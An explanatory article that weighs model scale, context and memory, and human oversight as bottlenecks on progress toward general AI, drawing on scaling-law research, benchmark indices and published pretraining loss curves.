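# What Limits Progress Toward General AI: Model Scale, Context Length, or Control of Autonomous Agents

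## The three proposed bottlenecks and how to test them

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, across fields. Researchers and forecasters disagree about what most limits progress toward it. Some point to scale, or how much goes into training a model. Others point to context and memory, which are how much a model can take into account at once and how much it keeps from one task to the next. Still others point to oversight, meaning people's ability to observe, evaluate, and stop or correct what AI systems do on their own. A company that thinks scale is the main limit will put its money into data centres, while one that thinks the main limit is oversight may hold back a model it has already trained.

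### From predicting text to acting

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and large models have many billions of them. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps of pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers start with random parameters and a real piece of text. The model assigns a probability to each token in the text, given the tokens before it. A formula turns those probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the actual tokens. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the actual text more likely.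 Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.5, the loss on this token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5; if it was 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens:

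$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means that on average the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the same sum gives the number of bits needed to store the text, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Losses are hard to compare between companies because, as the AI commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, different ways of cutting text into tokens, and different data, give different scores.

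Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leading companies rarely disclose their own figures, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a rough one in December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including those that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

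Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text well but is not yet good at completing tasks. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is scored, for example by checking it against the known answer to a maths problem or by running software tests. The training algorithm then changes the parameters to make output like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. RL also produced the reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Pretraining loss does not reflect this later training, because it is a property of the base model.

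A model's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, so task-specific information has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can consider at once. This information includes the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. Developers can add memory outside the model, such as a file of notes or a searchable archive, and some hope for continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after deployment.

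A model alone only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a program called a harness, which runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again, until the model outputs a message that the job is done or someone stops it. Each turn of the loop lengthens the history, so an agent that works for hours can fill a context window that would be ample for a conversation. In Raschka's division of labour, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

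### The case for each

The boldest version of the scale position is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, problems with context and control are largely symptoms of weak prediction. A better predictor should make better use of its context window and need less supervision because it makes fewer mistakes. Recent data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) also supports the position, showing that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

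Loss can fall without any increase in computing power, because better data and better algorithms also lower it. McCandlish's figures suggest that a model can advance the frontier without an enormous training run. Pachocki's argument therefore strongly supports the importance of training, but gives weaker support for the importance of size. Liao, Li and colleagues, in *Position: Agentic AI Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, reject the idea that scaling a single model is enough. They use theoretical derivations to argue that systems of several agents generalise better and more efficiently, whether the system only routes each task to a suitable agent or links many agents in a network. They also concede that current multi-agent systems are unstable.

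Some people think the main bottleneck is context and memory. They compare a brilliant new hire with a colleague of ten years, who knows which customer always pays late and why the last attempt at the project failed. The public text used to train models doesn't contain these facts, so training on more of it won't supply them, and a more capable model without them can only make better guesses. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, comes close to this view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, where he says the opportunity lies in infrastructure that extracts context from businesses and feeds it to models. This is advice about what kind of company to start, so it is weak evidence about general AI, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument's weakness is that a stronger model might be able to find the missing facts itself by searching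 the files and asking the right people.

The oversight position starts from the agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of scientists, developers have made substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight. The more such agents produce, the more there is to check, and the supply of competent checkers does not grow with the supply of chips. Oversight covers three activities, and each can fail while the others work:

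- **Observing** is knowing what an agent did. A complete log helps little if it runs to more pages than anyone will read.
- **Evaluating** is judging whether the work is right and what the system is capable of. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* complains that researchers often build benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, without formal notions of validity or reliability, so that an average score tells them little about why a model succeeds or where it will fail.
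- **Governing** is having the authority and the means to act on a judgement: to stop an agent, correct it, or delay the next model.

A laboratory could have excellent logs and still not know whether the research they record was sound. It could also know that a model was unsafe and release it anyway because a competitor was about to release its own.

### Relaxing one factor at a time

All three positions are plausible, and anecdotes for each are easy to find, so a testable definition of a bottleneck is more useful. The bottleneck at a given time is the factor that would speed progress most if it alone were relaxed. Researchers can identify it by relaxing each factor in turn, holding the others fixed, and comparing how much progress follows.

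A hypothetical software firm gets 100 bug reports a week and hands them to an agent. The model is skilled enough to fix 40 of them. Its context window can hold the code needed for 60. The firm's engineers have time to review 70 fixes, and nothing ships without review. Assuming that reports easy in one respect are also easy in the others, the smallest of the three numbers sets the output, so the firm ships 40 fixes a week.

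| What the firm changes | Skill | Context | Review | Fixes shipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 40 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Adds a better model | 90 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Then adds a larger window | 90 | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| Then hires more reviewers | 90 | 95 | 120 | 90 |

The better model more than doubles the skill figure, but output rises by only half because context becomes the bottleneck. After the firm buys the larger window, the bottleneck is review, and after the hiring it is skill again. If the firm had bought the larger window first, it would still have shipped 40 fixes and might have concluded that context does not matter. Any finding about a bottleneck therefore applies only to the system as it was when tested.

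Real factors are less rigid than this because they can partly substitute for one another. A better model may pick out the right file and so need less of the code in context, and an agent that tests its own fixes saves reviewers time. Substitution also distinguishes a bottleneck from a hard limit, which no available effort can raise or get around. The context window caps how many tokens a model can process at once, but an agent can keep working by replacing its long history with a summary, a technique called compaction that loses some detail. The window therefore makes long jobs harder, possibly much harder, without setting a maximum length for them.

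In practice, nobody can run the test cleanly, because a new model usually comes with changes to its data, reinforcement learning, context window and harness at once. Researchers have to look for cases where one factor changed much more than the others, or use statistics to separate their effects afterwards.

### Ability, reliance and permission

With the better model and larger window but no new reviewers, the firm could have had 90 working fixes and shipped only 70, though the other 20 might have been flawless. Review limited how far the firm could rely on the model without changing what the model could do.

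Much of the argument about bottlenecks confuses ability with reliability, but a very capable model can still be unreliable. heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the international report's finding that systems which excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Willison (2026) relays a later example from the developer Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. The model could direct many subordinate agents fairly well on long tasks, but two hours into this one it stopped to ask which of two obscure file names a reviewing program would write to, which Browne had no way of knowing. One tester's complaint doesn't establish a failure rate, but it does show how an agent can get through the hard part of a job and still need a person to supervise it.

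Permission to train stronger models is a separate possible limit on progress. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan has reservations about using loss as the measure but shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight. Under such a rule, a company might have to wait even if it had the knowledge and chips to train a stronger model. Oversight would then set the pace of progress even if it didn't make any model more capable.

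Scale may limit reliance as well as ability, because more training may be the best way to stop agents from asking silly questions about file names. Oversight can also limit ability, in addition to reliance and permission, when evaluation is weak. Reinforcement learning needs something to score each attempt, and where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, there is no reliable reward to train on.

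### A yardstick for progress

Seeing how much progress follows requires a way to measure progress, and general AI has no agreed one. Some people define general AI by economic value, as the ability to do most paid work. Others care about how quickly a system learns a task unlike anything in its training. A system could meet one of these standards and fail the other. Benchmarks avoid this disagreement by testing something specific, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly every new model scores close to the maximum.

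Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count, into one score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Because benchmarks overlap in the models tested on them, an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet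 gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.

The ECI ranks models well, but its units are much less reliable because they depend on modelling assumptions. On a benchmark with $\alpha_b = 1$, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88%, and a third to 95%. The index therefore counts a rise from 50% to 73% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 88% to 95%, solely because of the curve's shape. A different S-shaped curve could fit the data about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. That would change estimates of how fast models are improving. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points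 a year for non-reasoning models. This shows that capability is growing faster only to the extent that a point near 155 represents the same gain in capability as a point near 130.

Measuring capability with a single number also loses information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one quantity, but treat it as one for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks, including the temptation for developers to train toward the test. METR's time horizons instead rate models by how long human experts take to do the tasks the models can complete, but this measure has its own difficulties.

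The ECI is rough, but it allows something close to the bottleneck test. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast capability would rise if training compute stayed fixed and only algorithms improved. In their paper's original units, the frontier rose 0.55 a year, which is about 13 points on today's scale, and better algorithms alone accounted for roughly 0.3, a little over half. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, because the estimate depends on how much capability extra compute adds, and they could work that out for only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The central figures put algorithms slightly ahead of compute, but the uncertainty is too wide to rank them.

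Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* held the pretraining loss fixed instead. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ECI at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This is similar to Ho and colleagues' result, but partly by coincidence. A better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss at the same compute, so their calculation counts it as progress, while Ivanov's excludes it. If Ivanov's figure applied to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it applies, especially since a real cap would push companies to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

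Both calculations use benchmark scores, which measure only ability. If the software firm doubled its reviewers, it would ship more of its agent's work, but the model's ECI would not change.

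## Parameter counts from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

The simplest form of the scale position is that progress needs more parameters. For about two years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, most developers acted as if that were true. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Yet the developers trained all three on about the same amount of text, between 270 and 300 billion tokens.

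### The first scaling law

Developers favoured size largely because of work that OpenAI published in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, and recorded the loss of each. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

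$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $N_c$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The researchers found similar laws for data and compute, and saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the top of the range.

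Training compute is about $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a bigger model gets fewer tokens from the same budget. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power of 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

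The OpenAI team knew that their scaling law had to fail somewhere. Their rule for dividing compute increased the data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much data could support. They estimated that this would happen near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The rule turned out to be wrong well below that scale.

### Chinchilla

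For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes, each with the same compute budget, and compared their losses. The smallest models had too few parameters to benefit from all the text, the largest used up the budget after too little text, and a size in between had the lowest loss. Across nine budgets, they found that the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. In practice this came to roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

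Another of the methods was to fit one formula to all the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$L$, $N$ and $D$ are again the loss, the parameters and the training tokens. $E$, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. $A$ (406.4) and $B$ (410.7) set the size of these two terms, and the exponents set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

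| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter penalty | 406.4 / 7,800 = 0.052 | 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 410.7 / 1,635 = 0.251 | 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training text added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited parameter count did. With these constants, a model of infinite size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

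DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the prediction, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against Gopher's 60.0% and GPT-3's 43.9%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on four of the five tests that allow a direct comparison. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a few other details, and it had only this one pair of models at full scale. Still, Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, which makes it unlikely that parameter count was the bottleneck in 2022.

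Porian and colleagues later worked out why the two laws disagreed. They reproduced the OpenAI setup and found that the best model size grew as the 0.84 power of compute. (OpenAI's own exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment brought it down to 0.73.) OpenAI had left the model's last layer out of its count of operations, although that layer accounts for a large share of them in small models. Counting it brought the exponent to 0.71. The small models had also spent too much of their training in the warm-up, an initial period in which the adjustments to the parameters are deliberately small. Shortening the warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60, and choosing the batch size and other settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, matching DeepMind's. The schedule on which the adjustments shrink later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference. The three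 faults that did matter were worst in small models, so they distorted the trend that developers extrapolated to large ones.

### What the refit changed

DeepMind's published constants were also flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a figure. Fitting the same formula to them, they got 1.82 for $E$, 482 for $A$ and 2,085 for $B$, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The original team confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 had also made the data penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset.

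The new constants put Gopher at 2.00 and Chinchilla at 1.97, which halves the gap between them. The result about the infinite model also no longer holds, because a model of about two trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on Gopher's data, though it would take around eight times the compute.

The refit settled one inconsistency. With compute fixed, 1% more tokens means 1% fewer parameters, and loss is lowest when the two penalties, each multiplied by its own exponent, are equal. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for data, so a model designed to be optimal would have needed far more text, about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give 0.028 for both and a best ratio of about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The uncertainty is still large, and for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could not exclude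 any ratio between 4 and 40.

Another problem with adding the two penalties is that it assumes size and data don't interact. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the sum predicts. The Meta team raised the sum to a fitted power, which cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models larger and trained longer than any used in one of their fits. The old formula works well when size and data are roughly balanced and worst when one is very large relative to the other, as is the case for many current models.

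### Why the counts lost their meaning

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a dense model takes about $2N$ operations per token, so a company with many users has a reason to keep $N$ small. By the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens would match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which is far fewer than large services process.

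Developers call this overtraining, though the models are overtrained only by the standard of the training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the choice is deliberate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times past the Chinchilla ratio. Reinforcement learning adds to the incentive because the model must generate a great many attempts during training. A small recent model may therefore have had far more training than a large older one, a difference that the parameter count doesn't show.

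Mixture-of-experts models made parameter counts even harder to compare. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into blocks called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count affects how much the model can store, while the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, largely determines the compute. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, nearly ten times as many as GPT-3, but used only a small part of them at a time. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also doesn't carry over to these models. One participant in the forum debate *How to update if pre-training is dead* guessed that the best ratio might be 240 tokens per parameter for a model that uses one parameter in 32.

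By then outsiders often had no parameter counts to compare. OpenAI declined to give the size or training compute of GPT-4.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Researchers can sometimes estimate training compute from the chips a company used. In other cases they infer it from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for Claude 3 Opus. An estimate based on scores can't be used as evidence that compute produces high scores.

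### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is probably the closest modern test of model size. OpenAI presented it as its largest model and an example of scaling up pretraining, without the reasoning training it gave o1 and o3-mini. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* relays a guess that it had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, and therefore used ten times the compute. That would mean 5 to 7 trillion parameters in total and perhaps 600 billion active. These estimates are not based on released figures, but a remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, is consistent with them. *GPT 4.5* quotes him describing "aiming for another 10x jump" and having to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was big enough.

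The results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) allow a comparison with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, and with o3-mini, a model with reasoning training:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
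| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 was a large improvement over GPT-4o, although many people remember it as a failure. It scored higher on every benchmark listed, with the largest gains in factual knowledge and maths. Its rate of false answers on SimpleQA was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request.

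*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, at least ten times the price of GPT-4o. The model still lost to o3-mini on maths, science and bug fixing. It won clearly on factual knowledge and the freelance jobs, so reasoning training was no general substitute for a bigger model. But the maths scores would have led a company deciding on its next investment to fund reasoning training instead of a larger model.

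These comparisons don't isolate the effect of parameter count, because OpenAI also changed the data, the architecture and the later training, and GPT-4o's size is unknown. GPT-4.5 is decent evidence that a larger pretraining run still improved a model in early 2025. It is stronger evidence that larger runs were no longer the cheapest way to improve one.

### The claims of a wall

Headlines about the death of scaling appeared in late 2024, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5.

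Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better returns on training done after pretraining. Until late 2024, most laboratories spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. The techniques behind reasoning models then made the later stage much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer could replace a $200 million pretraining run with a $20 million one and still spend only $2 million on further training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

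If Epoch AI is right, the move away from larger models was temporary. When a training stage starts at 1% of the budget, spending on it can grow a hundredfold before it matches spending on the other stage, and after that a developer has to pay for both. The 2025 chip shortage would have discouraged a much larger training run anyway.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made a different argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pretraining had been a low-risk investment for companies because a larger run of the same recipe reliably produced a better model. But the data was finite, and he did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything, so he said it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought the most fundamental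 problem was that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a reward for each manoeuvre.

Sutskever also argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people showed that it worked at increasingly large scales. The objection seems right to the extent that finding an idea may take little computing power, while finding out which of fifty ideas will scale takes a lot. Sutskever has a stake in this argument because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and competes with laboratories that have raised much more. He also declined to say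 what the missing principle was, so nobody can test it.

Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). This is a much weaker claim than saying that pretraining has hit a wall. The fast fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 would contradict a wall but not the weaker claim, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text and still need far more examples than a person does. Sutskever also emphasizes learning from experience on the job, which puts him closer to the people who blame context and memory than to those who want more parameters.

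### Better data or better models

If extra parameters explain only part of the improvement in pretraining, better model recipes and better data may explain the rest. Patel and Han tried to separate these two effects. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a program trained to recognise useful text. They then trained new models on combinations of recipes and collections, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

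Since losses on different data aren't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They expressed each improvement as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. For example, if the old recipe needs 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new one needs 2.7 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3.7 times. They found a gain of 3.7 times for model recipes between 2019 and 2025, and 12.0 times for data.

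The two gains seemed largely independent. When Patel and Han crossed all seven recipes with all seven collections at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The savings in compute don't multiply, though. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of about three a year for pretraining.

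The experiments used very little compute. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP has a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run, and at the Chinchilla ratio it is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity. A frontier model may do better with more text of lower average quality, since strict filtering leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. The results also depend on the benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than OpenWebText, probably because none of those help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test could have ranked the collections quite differently. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning of the training settings, so the figure for models is less certain than its error bars suggest.

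Other work gives data a much smaller role. The forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* quotes an analysis in which training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as compute grows accounted for a factor of 2,700. Compared with an earlier estimate, the gap left for data and everything else was only about threefold. That analysis measured loss on a fixed body of text, which may miss much of the benefit of better data. Patel and Han's small runs, however, miss much of the benefit of changes that only help at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both explanations plausible, and they could both be right about different parts of the range.

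Patel and Han argue that model research mainly contributed by making larger runs possible, and they warn against concluding that it mattered little. As models, context lengths and clusters grow, the adjustments to the parameters can explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Mixture-of-experts designs, more stable arrangements of layers, and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's central operations, all pushed back those limits. A run too small to hit the limits doesn't capture the benefit of this work, so 3.7 is probably too low for the frontier, by an amount nobody has measured.

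The gain from data may be harder to repeat. Most of the collections are drawn from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and better filters can improve a fixed stock only so far. Laboratories also train on text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test whether this adds as much as new human text would.

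## OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of pretraining loss

Experiments with tiny models can't show whether pretraining still yields gains at the largest scale, and for years the companies that knew kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. He wrote that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Twelve days later, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. These two records are the best public evidence of what large training runs have achieved lately, though neither gives the size of the runs.

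### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI computed the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's reply, gives approximate values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

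| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The last two columns follow from the loss. The typical probability (a geometric mean) is one divided by the perplexity.

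The gain from 40% to 47% over several years is larger than it sounds because it multiplies over a passage. When the loss is lower by 0.15, the model typically gives a whole 100-token function $e^{15}$ times the probability, or about three million times.

Pachocki argues that tracking progress in prediction is the key to understanding how AI advances. He thinks capabilities emerge as the loss falls, and he expects further transformative ones between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

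The chart supports Pachocki only in part. thezvi points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although OpenAI's products improved enormously in between. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of that progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pachocki can reply that the later training drew out intelligence that was already in the base models. That may be right, but then the loss doesn't measure how much more could be drawn out.

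People have also linked particular losses to particular abilities only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is a forecast that something important will happen there, without specifying what.

### A sevenfold acceleration

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's points, joined at the date that gave the best fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

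A fall of 0.15 takes nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new one. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would need about three years to enter Pachocki's window at the old rate, or five months at the new one.

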